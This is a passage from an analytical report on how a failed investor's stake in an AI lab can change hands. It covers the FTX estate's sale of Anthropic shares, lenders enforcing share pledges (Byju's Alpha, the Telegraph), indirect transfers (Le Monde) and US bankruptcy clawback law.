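The estate sold the shares free of other people's claims, but the transfer restrictions in Anthropic's bylaws, its investor agreements and the notices on its share certificates stayed in force. Every buyer also agreed to be bound by those documents as if it had signed them originally.

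To close a sale, the estate needed transfer documents that included Anthropic's consent and an agreement between the estate, the buyer and Anthropic. If Anthropic had refused to sign, the estate could have asked the judge to order the transfer anyway, but that would have started the legal fight over transfer restrictions described in the previous section. The estate avoided that fight by accepting the restrictions.

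It is less clear that Anthropic could have bought the shares itself. The documents included a "Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement". In the usual US form, such an agreement lets investors, among others, match outside offers for shares that founders are selling. If Anthropic's agreement followed that form, it gave whoever owned FTX's shares a right to buy founders' shares, but Anthropic had no right to match an offer for FTX's shares.

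Anthropic's power over the buyers therefore more likely came from its bylaws, but the version in force at the sale took effect on March 30, 2023, four months after FTX filed for bankruptcy. If that version introduced the board-approval rule, the estate could have argued that Delaware law exempted its older shares. That argument would have failed if the rule was already in the bylaws when FTX received its stock. FTX might also have accepted transfer restrictions in one of the investor agreements.

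### Why Saudi buyers were missing

On the day the estate signed with its 24 buyers, CNBC cited unnamed sources in reporting that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a shareholder because of national security concerns, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, also citing CNBC, adds that Anthropic's founders had the right to reject potential investors but were not involved in the fundraising.

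Neither account mentions a government order. The consent requirement in the sale agreement is enough to explain how Anthropic could keep a buyer out. The founders may have acted through the board or under a separate contractual right. Either way, Anthropic seems to have made the decision before the judge considered any Saudi fund as a buyer, so it never had to defend its reasons in court.

The estate had little reason to object because it could find enough buyers without Saudi money. If a Saudi fund had offered $40 a share for the March block, refusing it would have cost creditors almost $300 million, and they could have demanded a hearing on whether Anthropic was allowed to reject the buyer. The estate already expected to repay customers in full, at the value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, which made a dispute over getting the highest price less likely.

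Anthropic objected to one country rather than to Gulf governments in general, since Mubadala was the largest buyer. It also became more open to money from the region. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion funding round in September 2025. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined the $65 billion round of May 2026. A board that can reject buyers can also change its mind about them, particularly when it needs money. A lab that wants a lasting ban on some kinds of owner should put it in the charter, where removing it would take a shareholder vote.

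### Whether the shares carried votes

Cryptonewz reported that FTX's shares carried no votes. The report makes at least one mistake, placing the bankruptcy court in New York. But its claim about the shares has some support in a later Anthropic charter, from before the company's listing, which gave a board seat to holders of "voting" preferred stock. That wording implies that Anthropic also had non-voting preferred stock.

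FTX's shares probably carried no general voting rights, though the sale agreement does not settle this. Buyers had to join Anthropic's voting agreement, but such agreements can also cover non-voting investors, for instance by requiring them to sell their shares if the whole company is sold. The sale agreement also does not transfer a board seat.

An assessor in 2024 would still have needed to check Anthropic's January charter for a conversion rule like the one that now covers Class N stock. If FTX's shares had carried such a rule, the sale would have given votes to 24 investors even though FTX had none.

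Even without a general vote, the estate may have had a veto. Delaware law gives a class of stock a vote on charter amendments that would harm it, and gives a single series its own vote if an amendment would harm that series but not the rest of the class. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum cited a $4 billion valuation for the funding round and put the stake of FTX and the other Series B investors at about 14%. On those figures, the round raised about $560 million, and FTX's $500 million bought nearly 90% of the series. The estate alone could then have blocked a charter change that harmed only Series B. After the sale, no single holder could have done so unless Mubadala, whose March purchase gave it only about a third of the series, also bought many of the shares sold in June.

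### If FTX had held votes or a board seat

Neither FTX nor Mubadala could have chosen Anthropic's board alone, even if FTX's shares had carried ordinary votes and a quarter of Anthropic's stock had carried none. FTX would have had 10.5% of the vote (7.84 ÷ 75), and Mubadala would have had about 3.9% after its purchase.

The votes would have mattered more in a dispute over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because a supermajority of stockholders could still overrule the trustees at the time. If the threshold had been 75%, FTX's block would have supplied 14% of the votes needed to weaken the trust, or 42% of the votes needed to stop such a change. A single buyer of the block could therefore have done more to protect the trust than to weaken it, but twenty-four buyers would probably have split their votes.

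Voting rights would also have changed who wanted the shares. A fund that only wants its shares to rise in value has little use for voting rights, but a competitor or a foreign government might pay extra for them. The estate would have had to consider those higher offers seriously, and Anthropic would have needed to reject more bidders, with more money at stake for creditors each time.

A board seat could have caused trouble before any sale. If FTX had held a personal right to appoint a director, the estate could have tried to use it before the sale, when the right would probably have ended. If the right had belonged to holders of Series B stock, the estate could have filled the seat on its own for 16 months. The director would have owed duties to Anthropic but would have relied on people whose task was to raise cash for FTX's creditors to keep the job. After the sale, Mubadala would have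 had the largest say over the seat. US officials might then have examined its purchase more closely, because a foreign state investor would have helped choose a director of an AI lab.

None of this would have given FTX's estate control of Anthropic, but it suggests that giving FTX no votes or board seats in 2021 protected Anthropic more than anything it could have done in bankruptcy court.

### How much depended on luck

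The rise in Anthropic's share price did the most to prevent a dispute over the sale. FTX had paid about $11 for each share that its estate sold for $30. If the price had fallen to $5, the whole stake would have raised only about $220 million, and creditors would have had a much stronger reason to insist on selling to the highest bidder. They might also have sued Anthropic over its consent right, since delay would have cost them less than a low price.

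The estate could also wait to sell. It already had $6.4 billion in cash when the judge approved the sale, so it did not need the Anthropic money to keep operating. No lender seems to have had a claim on the shares that would have let it force an earlier sale. Prosecutors had not seized them either, although they had seized Bankman-Fried's shares in Robinhood, the stockbroking app. An estate short of cash would have found it harder to walk away from a sale in June 2023, before Amazon's investment made Anthropic more attractive.

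Competition among bidders helped Anthropic as well as creditors. PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* describes interest from several state funds, and the final list of buyers also included trading firms, charities and individuals. Because others were ready to pay, Anthropic could turn one bidder away without stopping the sale.

The relatively small size of FTX's stake made all of this easier. Mubadala's $500 million purchase was unusually large for the March sale, but it would take about 200 purchases of that size to buy SoftBank's OpenAI stake, which SoftBank recorded at $99.6 billion in September 2026. A seller of that stake would probably have to accept a lower price, a slower sale or a few very powerful buyers.

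The outcome was only partly luck. Anthropic had written restrictions in place before the March sale, and the estate and its buyers accepted them. The buyers also joined the existing investor agreements, so Anthropic did not have to negotiate new terms with each buyer. Those steps would be worth taking in a worse market, although a desperate estate might resist them.

### What the shares would be worth now

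Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading in November 2026 at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). They fell 8.5% the next day (Radar Digital, *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%*, 2026), to about $89. With roughly 13.4 billion shares, Anthropic was then worth about $1.19 trillion.

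Some reports give much higher totals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, put Anthropic's value at more than $2 trillion when the shares opened at $111.50. A value that high would require about 18 billion shares, so the figure may include stock Anthropic has yet to issue to staff. Counting those shares raises the company's value but reduces the percentage that FTX's shares would represent.

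Comparing $89 with the $30 that buyers paid in 2024 understates their gain, because Anthropic must have split its stock since then. FTX's 44.5 million shares were 7.84% of the company, so Anthropic had about 570 million shares in early 2024, and fundraising alone cannot explain an increase to 13.4 billion. A split gives every holder more shares without changing anyone's percentage, so percentages are easier to work with.

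Dilution does reduce the percentage. In the September 2025 round, new investors got about 7.1% of Anthropic ($13 billion ÷ $183 billion), and in May 2026 they got 6.7% ($65 billion ÷ $965 billion). Anthropic then sold 1.127 billion shares in its listing, and it sold partners about 313 million more in the private sale if they paid the same $83. If all these shares were new, they came to 10.8% of the company. A holder who bought nothing in any of these sales would have kept about 77% of its original percentage:

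7.84% × 0.929 × 0.933 × 0.892 = 6.1%

| Dilution since early 2024 | Remaining stake | Value at about $89 a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.84% | $93 billion |
| Only the three share issues above | 6.1% | $72 billion |
| Half of the original percentage | 3.9% | $47 billion |
| 60% of the original percentage | 3.1% | $37 billion |

The $72 billion figure is too high because it leaves out dilution from other funding rounds, shares issued to staff and any other stock Anthropic issued to Amazon and Google after early 2024. A range of $35 billion to $60 billion seems more likely. Even the bottom of that range is 26 times what the estate received.

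The estate's decision to sell may have been reasonable. In 2024 nobody could have counted on such a rise, and FTX's customers had claims fixed in dollars at the date of the bankruptcy. Once the estate had enough to pay them, a fall in the shares' value would have hurt them more than a further rise would have helped. An estate in that position tends to sell when it can pay its creditors, even if the asset may become far more valuable later.

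A failed investor's shares in a lab may therefore be sold early and at a low price, at a time that suits the investor's creditors. If dilution has since halved each earlier shareholder's percentage, the shares Mubadala bought for $500 million would now be worth about $17 billion. If the shares had carried votes, Mubadala would have acquired those at the 2024 price too.

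## When lenders take pledged shares

FTX's estate could take its time selling its Anthropic shares partly because no lender seems to have had a claim on them. If a shareholder has pledged its lab shares, the lender may be able to vote them on the day of a default and sell them within weeks. The lender usually doesn't need a court's approval, and the lab may find out only afterwards.

### From the pledge to the sale

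Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted with some variations, governs most pledges of shares. The borrower signs an agreement that gives the lender a claim on the shares. The lender protects that claim against other creditors by filing a public notice or taking "control" of the shares. Control puts it ahead of lenders that only filed. The lender can take control of paper certificates by holding them with a signed endorsement. If the shares exist only as entries in the lab's register, the lender usually needs the lab to agree to follow its instructions, and the lab can refuse even if the shareholder wants it to agree.

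A lab has the most influence before the lender pays out the loan. Banks that lend against a large block of shares often ask the company that issued them to confirm that it doesn't object to the pledge or to a later sale, and the lab can attach conditions to its answer.

Article 9 leaves the definition of default to the loan agreement. Missing a payment nearly always counts, but a shareholder that pays all its debts on time may still default if its accounts are late, it exceeds a debt limit or the shares fall in value.

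Under Delaware law, a borrower normally keeps voting the shares it has pledged, but most pledge agreements give the lender an irrevocable proxy to use after a default. Young Conaway's *Delaware Corporate Updates January 2025* (2025) summarises *Alcon v. Aurion*, which involved a weaker proxy. Alcon owned 40% of Aurion Biotech and, to avoid an accounting problem, had given Aurion's executives a proxy over its votes above 19%. The Court of Chancery let Alcon revoke the proxy and vote its full stake against Aurion's planned listing. A lender's proxy should be harder to revoke because it secures a debt, so the decision is more worrying for a lab that relies on proxies from its own investors.

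After a default, the lender can recover its money from the shares in three ways.

| Method | How it works | Can the lender end up with the shares? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public sale | The lender advertises an auction | Yes, and it can bid the debt instead of cash |
| Private sale | The lender negotiates with chosen buyers | Generally not, if the shares are unlisted |
| Keeping the shares | The lender cancels some or all of the debt in exchange for them | Yes |

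Every part of a sale must be "commercially reasonable", including its timing and terms. The lender must also give notice, and ten days is enough for a business loan. Even a public auction of unlisted shares would probably admit only professional or wealthy investors, since securities law restricts offers of unregistered shares to the general public.

Suppose a lender is owed $3 billion and sells the shares for $3.4 billion, at a cost of $50 million. It must pass the remaining $350 million to any junior lenders with a claim on the shares, and then to the borrower. If the shares fetch only $2.5 billion, the borrower normally still owes $550 million.

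There is no such surplus if the lender keeps the shares. The lender can propose to take them in exchange for the whole debt, and the borrower is treated as accepting if it doesn't object within 20 days. A borrower in chaos that misses that deadline could lose $5 billion of shares over a $3 billion debt. The borrower can prevent any of these outcomes by paying the full debt and the lender's costs before the lender completes the deal.

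The lender has to notify the borrower, any guarantors and certain other secured creditors of the sale, but not the lab. The lab may first learn of the sale when the buyer asks it to update its share register. It can then refuse to register a transfer that breaks a restriction binding on the buyer.

A transfer restriction may work better against a lender than against a bankruptcy estate. The sections of the Bankruptcy Code that can override a restriction don't apply outside bankruptcy, and a buyer from the lender gets only the borrower's rights in the shares. But US courts tend to read transfer restrictions narrowly. A rule against "selling" shares may not cover a pledge or a forced sale by a lender.

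The type of lender also affects who ends up with the shares. US banking rules generally limit how long a bank can keep shares it has taken over for a bad debt, so it will look for a buyer. A private credit fund or a foreign state's investment company may have made the loan hoping to own the shares.

### What a bankruptcy filing would stop

If the borrower files for bankruptcy before the lender has completed a sale, the automatic stay normally stops the lender from selling the shares or voting them by proxy, even if the lender has already put them in its own name. In *United States v. Whiting Pools* (1983), the Supreme Court held that property the tax authorities had seized but not yet sold still belonged in the estate. Once a lender has completed a sale, a filing comes too late to stop it.

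The stay generally protects only the company that files. If a parent company files for bankruptcy but the subsidiary that owns the lab shares does not, a lender to whom the subsidiary pledged those shares can still sell them.

Congress also exempted many financial contracts from the stay so that one bankruptcy would not freeze the securities markets. A bank can enforce a "securities contract", which includes a margin loan, despite the stay. The congressional report on the current wording limited the exemption to what the securities industry commonly calls margin loans, excluding other loans secured by shares. A court might have to decide whether a multibillion-dollar loan against unlisted lab shares qualifies. Until one does, an assessor shouldn't assume the stay would stop a bank from enforcing such a loan.

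The borrower's board must also approve a voluntary filing. A lender with a pledge over shares in the borrower itself may be able to replace the board before it can file.

### How lenders took over Byju's Alpha in a day

Byju's Alpha was a Delaware company with no business of its own. Its owner, the Indian education technology company Think and Learn, used it to borrow $1.2 billion in November 2021. An affiliate pledged all 1,000 shares of Byju's Alpha as security. Thirty-seven financial institutions bought the loan, and GLAS Trust Company acted as their agent, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's judgment in *Ravindran v. GLAS Trust Company LLC* (Valihura, 2024).

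The default in this case was a missed deadline for a guarantee, not a missed payment. The loan agreement required another company in the group, Whitehat, to guarantee the debt by April 1, 2022. Whitehat needed permission from India's central bank, which in August 2022 abolished the exception Whitehat was relying on. The lenders moved the deadline twice and then agreed several times to hold off on enforcement. In amendments to the agreement, the borrower's side acknowledged that it had missed the final deadline and that only the lenders could waive the default.

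GLAS acted on March 3, 2023, at the request of lenders with more than half of the debt. In a single day, it:

1. served a default notice, which made the whole loan due and activated the pledge
2. moved all 1,000 shares into its own name and signed an irrevocable proxy recording its power to vote them
3. changed the bylaws so that shareholders could set the size of the board and fill vacancies
4. removed the sole director, Riju Ravindran, and appointed Timothy Pohl

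Pohl then removed the company's officers.

GLAS and Pohl waited two months before asking the Court of Chancery to confirm what they had done. The borrower's side argued that the change in Indian rules had made the guarantee impossible. The court replied that the central bank had published a draft of the change before anyone signed the loan, and that the agreement put the risk on the borrower's side. It upheld Pohl's appointment in November 2023 but declined to rule on the bylaw about the board's size. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in September 2024, relying on the amendments as proof of a default. By then Pohl had run the company for 18 months and put it into chapter 11.

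Lenders could not take over an AI lab in this way through one investor's minority stake, even one as large as SoftBank's in OpenAI. But if the pledge covers shares in the company that owns the lab shares, lenders can replace that company's board and use every right the company has against the lab.

The lenders in the Byju's case could also sell their parts of the loan, and a majority could order GLAS to act. Under similar terms, a rival lab or a foreign state could buy just over half of a shareholder's debt and then decide whether to enforce the pledge. The buyer would not appear on any list of the lab's shareholders until it enforced the pledge.

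### The Telegraph, 2023 to 2026

The Barclay family bought the Telegraph, a British newspaper, in 2004 for £665 million. By June 2023 the family reportedly owed about £1 billion to Bank of Scotland, part of Lloyds Banking Group (Ponsford, 2023, *Barclays ousted as buyer sought for Telegraph and Spectator*). The bank appointed two receivers from the restructuring firm AlixPartners to take charge of the shares in B.UK Limited, rather than the newspaper itself. B.UK, a Bermuda holding company, indirectly owned both the Telegraph and The Spectator magazine.

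The receivers then changed the boards of companies lower in the ownership chain. AlixPartners (2023) announced that they had removed Aidan and Howard Barclay and a third director from the Telegraph's board and appointed two independent directors. Two other directors, including the chief executive, stayed. The Telegraph was profitable, and its daily business continued as before. No one had transferred shares in the newspaper company itself, so a rule requiring consent to such transfers would not have applied.

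Lloyds planned to auction the Telegraph and The Spectator for about £600 million, as Reuters' *Telegraph faces sale after UK lender takes control of owners* reported, citing Sky News. In November the Barclays offered to repay the bank with a loan from RedBird IMI, a joint venture between the US investment firm RedBird Capital and International Media Investments (IMI), which was owned by a member of the United Arab Emirates government. RedBird IMI would get an option to turn the loan into ownership of the Telegraph.

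The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) examined the loan as well as the option. Its *Proposed loan repayment agreement and RedBird IMI ‘rescue package’* (2023) warned that RedBird IMI might influence the newspaper as a lender, and might gain control if the family defaulted again. RedBird IMI replied that the option was still a draft and that IMI would be a fully passive investor. The culture secretary, Lucy Frazer, still ordered an investigation. DCMS's *Public Interest Intervention Notice* (2023) points out that the investors could later change any voluntary promise.

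The family repaid Lloyds soon afterwards, ending the auction, according to Enders Analysis' *Auction of the Telegraph and Spectator ends* (2023). RedBird IMI got ahead of the other bidders by paying off the lender.

In January 2024 RedBird IMI moved the company that would buy the Telegraph into a new partnership. It called this a "practical and technical step" to make clear that IMI was passive (DCMS, 2024). Frazer issued a second notice to cover the new structure. An order that month also barred any transfer of the Telegraph's ownership without the minister's written consent, as Nandy (2025), a later culture secretary, reminded Parliament in *Telegraph Media Group*.

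RedBird IMI gave up its bid that spring and set out to sell its option. A group led by RedBird Capital tried to buy the newspaper but had withdrawn by November 2025. RedBird IMI then agreed to exclusive talks with DMGT, the Daily Mail's owner, according to Nandy (2025), in *Media mergers*. In February 2026 the minister sent DMGT's bid for investigation because it might reduce the range of views in the British press. Nandy (2026), in *Update on the proposed acquisition of Telegraph Media Group Holdings*, still described the Barclays' holding company as the Telegraph's owner.

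DCMS's *Proposed sale of the Telegraph to Axel Springer update* (2026) records that on April 14 the minister allowed RedBird IMI's vehicle to sell the option to the German publisher Axel Springer. Axel Springer completed the £575 million purchase on June 30, according to Reuters' *Germany's Axel Springer closes acquisition of Telegraph Media Group*. Katz's *Axel Springer to Cut 100 Telegraph Jobs in AI Overhaul* (2026) reported that by October the company planned to cut about 100 jobs.

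RedBird IMI never owned the Telegraph, but for two years its option let it choose which buyers to negotiate with. An assessor should therefore look for options over a lab's shares, or over the companies that own them, as well as for pledges.

### A law that looks above the registered owner

The UK changed its law in May 2024 in response to RedBird IMI's bid. The new rules apply retroactively to deals made since March 13 of that year, according to Mitchell and Coleman's *UK prohibits foreign state ownership of UK newspapers*. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, if the competition regulator finds that a deal would give a foreign power control or influence over a newspaper, the minister must block or reverse it.

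The Act defines influence broadly. A foreign power has influence if it holds any share in the newspaper's owner, directly or through a chain of companies, however small the stake at each link. The power to appoint or remove a director also counts, as does any other ability to influence the newspaper's policy. Senior members of a foreign government count as foreign powers even when they invest privately, so IMI could not have relied on being privately owned.

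A definition this broad also catches harmless investors. The original rule covered a state pension fund with 1% of a company that owns 10% of a newspaper, an indirect interest of 0.1%. In July 2025 the government began to let state-owned investors hold up to 15% if they stay passive. Two respondents to a later consultation doubted that indirect holdings should count in full towards a combined 15% limit for investors from different states. The government kept the same limit for direct and indirect holdings because separate limits would have complicated the rules (*Government response to the consultation on the draft Enterprise Act 2002*, 2025).

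### Le Monde and the sale of a shareholder

Journalists at the French daily Le Monde faced an indirect transfer in October 2018. The newspaper's two main shareholders were the banker Matthieu Pigasse and the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel. Pigasse owned his stake through a holding company, Le Nouveau Monde, and he sold 49% of that company to the Czech energy billionaire Daniel Kretinsky. Le Nouveau Monde's stake in the newspaper did not change.

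Le Monde's "independence group" of journalists, other staff, readers and small shareholders owned about a quarter of the business but could not stop the sale. After protests from the newsroom, Niel and Pigasse promised the group a right to approve or reject any new controlling shareholder, and signed the agreement in September 2019. Kretinsky kept his interest until 2023, when he agreed to sell it to Niel.

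Even if the approval right had existed in 2018, it might not have covered the sale. Kretinsky bought just under half of the holding company, and Pigasse kept the majority. Control did not change unless their contract gave Kretinsky vetoes or a path to a majority. In the Telegraph receivership, by contrast, control of the holding company changed without a sale.

| What the rule covers | Would it catch the Telegraph receivership? | Would it catch Pigasse's sale? |
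| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfers of the company's own shares | No | No |
| A change in who controls a shareholder | Yes | Probably not |
| A purchase of 10% or more of a shareholder | Probably not, since receivers don't buy shares | Yes |

A lab would need the last two rules together to cover both cases. It would also need to apply them at every level of ownership, because a buyer can keep control through a chain of companies while its economic interest shrinks. Suppose a holding company owns 10% of a lab's voting shares. A buyer with 51% of the holding company controls all of those votes but has an economic interest of only 5.1%. If the buyer holds that 51% through another company of which it owns 51%, its economic interest falls to 2.6%, but it may still control all 10% of the votes. A rule that measured only economic interests would miss most of the buyer's voting power.

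Rules about indirect transfers are harder to apply when the parent company is listed, as SoftBank Group is. A workable rule would ignore ordinary trading in the parent's shares and apply when someone gains control of the parent or buys a large block of its shares.

### What to check in the lab's documents

An assessor should start with the definition of "transfer" in the charter, the bylaws and the investor agreements. If it mentions only sales, a shareholder can probably pledge its shares without the lab's consent. A good definition also covers pledges, options, proxies and transfers without the owner's agreement. Anthropic's warning to investors in February 2026 referred to "any interest in Anthropic stock", which could include a lender's claim.

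The pledge agreement determines who votes after a default, but the lab may never have seen it. The lab can require a copy before consenting to the pledge. If the shares are non-voting, the assessor also needs to know whether they gain votes when the lender registers them in its own name, or only when it sells them. Under a rule like the one for Anthropic's Class N stock, a bank could acquire votes that its borrower never had if registration alone gives the shares votes.

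The lender should have agreed in writing to follow the same transfer restrictions as the borrower, and to make any buyer of the shares follow them too. Without that promise, the lab would have to argue about what the lender knew when it made the loan. The promise should also bind anyone who buys the loan, and the loan agreement should specify whether a competitor can buy the loan. If the lab has instead given the lender a letter allowing it to sell the shares to anyone, the restriction gives the lab very little protection.

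The lab also needs a way to respond when control of its shareholder changes. Its bylaws can't cancel a sale of shares in a Bermuda or Japanese holding company, but they can limit the holding company's rights in the lab, for instance by suspending its votes until the board approves the new owner. Delaware law would require the charter to provide a clear basis for suspending votes. A rule that applies to every change of control, whatever the reason, is less likely to violate the ban on clauses triggered by bankruptcy.

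For SoftBank's OpenAI stake, these checks have to cover loans to Vision Fund 2 and to the companies above it in the ownership chain, because a lender with no claim on any OpenAI shares may still be able to take over the company that votes them.

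## Clawbacks of investments, buybacks and grants

Clawbacks can cost a lab money even if a failed shareholder's shares end up with a harmless buyer. FTX's estate sold its Anthropic shares, but it demanded money back from AI safety nonprofits, other companies FTX had invested in, and Binance, a rival exchange that had once owned part of FTX. The recipients' risk of having to repay depended mainly on what FTX had received in exchange.

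### What an estate can recover

US bankruptcy law gives an estate three main claims.

| Claim | What the estate must show | How far back it reaches | Main defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference (section 547) | The debtor was insolvent when it paid an existing debt, and the creditor got more than it would have in a liquidation | 90 days, or a year for insiders | The payment was routine, or the creditor gave something new of equal value |
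| Actual fraud (section 548) | The debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors | Two years | The recipient acted in good faith and gave value |
| Constructive fraud (section 548) | The debtor was insolvent and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" | Two years | The debtor was solvent, or the price was fair |

Constructive fraud doesn't require anyone to have lied. Under the U.S. Code, it can also apply to a debtor that was solvent but had unreasonably little capital, or expected to run up debts it couldn't pay. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, the estate has to prove insolvency in a fraud case, while courts presume it in a preference case.

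Section 544(b) lets the estate get around the two-year limit by using the rights a creditor would have had under state law, and *Enhancing the Estate* notes that trustees commonly do this. Delaware's fraudulent transfer law generally reaches back four years. The estate then normally has two years from the start of the bankruptcy to sue, so a recipient could face a lawsuit almost six years after the payment.

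Preferences are a small risk for a lab that sells shares, because the lab usually isn't the investor's creditor. A late instalment may be an exception. If an investor owed a lab $1 billion for shares, paid it and filed for bankruptcy 60 days later, the estate might call the payment a preference. The lab would answer that it issued $1 billion of shares in exchange for the money.

Under section 550, the estate can pursue the first recipient, anyone the payment was meant to benefit, and later recipients. A later recipient is safe if it gave value in good faith and didn't know the estate could undo the original payment. Suppose an insolvent company gives $10 million to a foundation, which grants $2 million to a university and pays $1 million for computing at the market price. The computing supplier can keep its money, but the university may have to give back the grant.

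Section 546(e), a safe harbour for securities trades, generally stops an estate from undoing a payment connected with a securities contract if a qualifying financial firm made or received it. A payment usually doesn't qualify just because it passed through an ordinary bank account, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that courts must look past intermediaries. But a large investor can itself qualify as a "financial participant", for instance with $1 billion of securities and similar contracts outstanding with outsiders. A lab that sold overpriced shares to such an investor might be able to keep the whole price. The safe harbour doesn't block a federal claim of actual fraud or protect someone who simply received a gift.

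Other countries have their own time limits. English law reaches back two years for gifts and sales at an undervalue. A Japanese bankruptcy trustee can undo gifts made in the six months before the debtor stopped paying its debts, whatever the debtor intended.

### Three payments of $500 million

Suppose that, a year before filing for bankruptcy, an insolvent investor makes three payments of $500 million each. The first buys shares worth $500 million from one lab, the second buys shares worth only $300 million from another, and the third is a gift to a nonprofit. All three recipients act in good faith, and the safe harbour doesn't apply.

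| What the investor received | Can the estate undo the payment? | What the recipient keeps | What it must repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares worth $500 million | Only if it proves actual fraud | $500 million | Nothing |
| Shares worth $300 million | Yes | $300 million | $200 million |
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing | $500 million |

A lab that acted in good faith and sold its shares at a fair price can keep the investor's money, even if the investor was running a fraud. Section 548(c) lets a good-faith recipient keep a payment to the extent that it gave value for it, and fairly priced shares count as full value. The estate keeps the shares and can sell them.

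The lab that overcharged gave value for only $300 million of the payment. "Reasonably equivalent" doesn't mean equal, and no fixed percentage separates a fair price from an unfair one. In *BFP v. Resolution Trust Corp* (1994), a case about a foreclosure sale, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that Congress had avoided the phrase "fair market value" in section 548. A lab might therefore be able to defend the price if its shares were worth $450 million, but it would struggle if they were worth only $300 million, or 60% of the price.

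The nonprofit gave the investor nothing in return, so its good faith doesn't protect it. It owes the full $500 million even if it has already spent the money on the work the investor wanted.

Good faith matters most when the price was fair. If the first lab had known that the investor was spending stolen money, it would lose its defence to an actual-fraud claim and might have to repay all $500 million. The Bankruptcy Code doesn't define good faith, but courts generally ask whether the recipient knew that the debtor was insolvent or dishonest, or had reason to investigate whether it was. A lab that ignored obvious warnings could have trouble showing good faith even if nobody told it about the fraud.

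Courts measure value on the date of the payment, so the lab would owe nothing if the $500 million of shares later fell to $50 million. But the estate could then recover little by selling the shares, so it would have more reason to sue, and it might argue that they had been overpriced from the start. A lab is therefore most likely to face this kind of claim after its valuation has collapsed, when it can least afford to pay.

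### Could FTX's estate have demanded Anthropic's cash?

In the weeks after FTX failed, people associated with the AI groups it had funded, including Anthropic, feared that they would have to return the money, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

Parts of a clawback claim against Anthropic would have been easy to make. FTX signed its first investment document 13 months before it failed, well within the two-year limit. The estate has alleged that FTX's trading arm, Alameda, was already about $2.7 billion short of covering its debts in July 2021.

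The estate would have found it harder to show that FTX paid too much. Other investors bought the same series of shares, and a price that several independent investors accept is good evidence of value. But FTX seems to have supplied nearly 90% of the money in that round, so the estate could have argued that FTX largely set the price itself. The form of the investment would have complicated the argument further, because FTX first signed a SAFE and a court would have had to value an uncertain right to future shares.

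A claim of actual fraud would have met a different objection, that investing in a promising AI company has an obvious legitimate purpose. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Orders on Motions to Dismiss* dealt with FTX's purchase of Embed, a stock-clearing company, which the estate argued had helped FTX to appear profitable. The court found that the complaint did not adequately allege fraudulent intent, because it also suggested legitimate purposes for the deal. Even if the estate had proved fraud in the Anthropic investment, Anthropic could have kept the money to the extent that it had given value in good faith.

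Selling the shares was better for creditors. The sales raised about $1.3 billion, while even a completely successful claim for the cash would have recovered only $500 million, perhaps with interest. In theory, the estate could have sold the shares and also sued for any overpayment. If the shares had been worth only $300 million when FTX bought them, that suit could have added $200 million. But the estate needed Anthropic's cooperation to transfer the shares, and a lawsuit would have put the sale at risk.

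Anthropic would have found a $500 million demand hard to meet in 2023, because most of the money it had raised by mid-2022 came from FTX. It would probably have had to ask a new investor to replace the cash in the year it was setting up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that investor could have asked for a weaker trust in return.

When a failed investor's stake is less valuable, the investor's estate may sue to recover the money invested. FTX put about $1 billion into Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin-mining company, in 2021, according to Silicon UK's *FTX Reaches Settlement With Clinton-Linked K5*. CoinDesk's *FTX estate sets next creditor payout date* (2026) reports that the estate sued to recover about that much and that Genesis was still fighting the suit in January 2026.

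The estate recovered money more easily from Modulo Capital, a hedge fund in the Bahamas that had received $475 million from Alameda in 2022. CoinDesk's *FTX Bankruptcy Estate to Claw Back $460M From Modulo Capital* (2023) describes a settlement that would return about 97% of the money, including $404 million in cash. A fund that hasn't spent its money can settle quickly, but an AI lab will usually have spent much of an investment on chips and salaries within a year or two.

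### The customers' claim to the shares

Some FTX customers argued that the Anthropic shares belonged to them, not the estate. Under FTX's terms of service, customers kept ownership of their deposits. If Alameda had bought the shares with those deposits, a court could have treated Alameda as holding the shares in trust for the customers. Property that a debtor holds only for someone else does not go to the debtor's creditors.

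Customers were owed a fixed sum in dollars because they were treated as creditors. If they had been treated as owners of the shares, they could have kept the profit from selling them, or held on to a stake that might now be worth $35 billion or more.

The customers would have had to trace their deposits into the shares, which was difficult because FTX and Alameda had mixed customer deposits with other money. It would also have been hard to explain why it was fair for some customers to own the investment that did best while others were left with worthless coins, since Alameda had bought many assets with the same pool of money.

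The customers' claim could have blocked the sale, because an estate can't sell what it doesn't own. It threatened Anthropic's cash much less, because someone who gives fair value for stolen money without knowing about the theft can generally keep it. The customers' best claim was therefore to the shares Alameda had received.

No court decided who was right. The sale order left the customers' rights undecided, and the bankruptcy plan later settled them. A related dispute shows how the settlement worked. FTX Digital Markets, the Bahamian subsidiary that held the licence for the FTX.com exchange, had its own liquidators. FTX asked the US court to declare that the subsidiary owned none of the group's cryptocurrency or cash. The subsidiary responded with its own claims, the largest for about $7.7 billion.

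FTX's *Debtors' Motion for Entry of an Order* (2024) asked the court to approve a compromise in which the two sides would pool the disputed assets and customers would get substantially the same payments at the same time, whether they claimed in the US or the Bahamas. The compromise depended on FTX's bankruptcy plan, which took effect on January 3, 2025, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss*. Under the plan, customers received the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy, plus interest, but no Anthropic shares.

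A lab would have good reason to want the same result if another shareholder turned out to have invested stolen money. If the customers had won, a vast number of former FTX customers might have claimed Anthropic shares without having agreed to the company's transfer restrictions.

### Grants to AI safety and effective altruism groups

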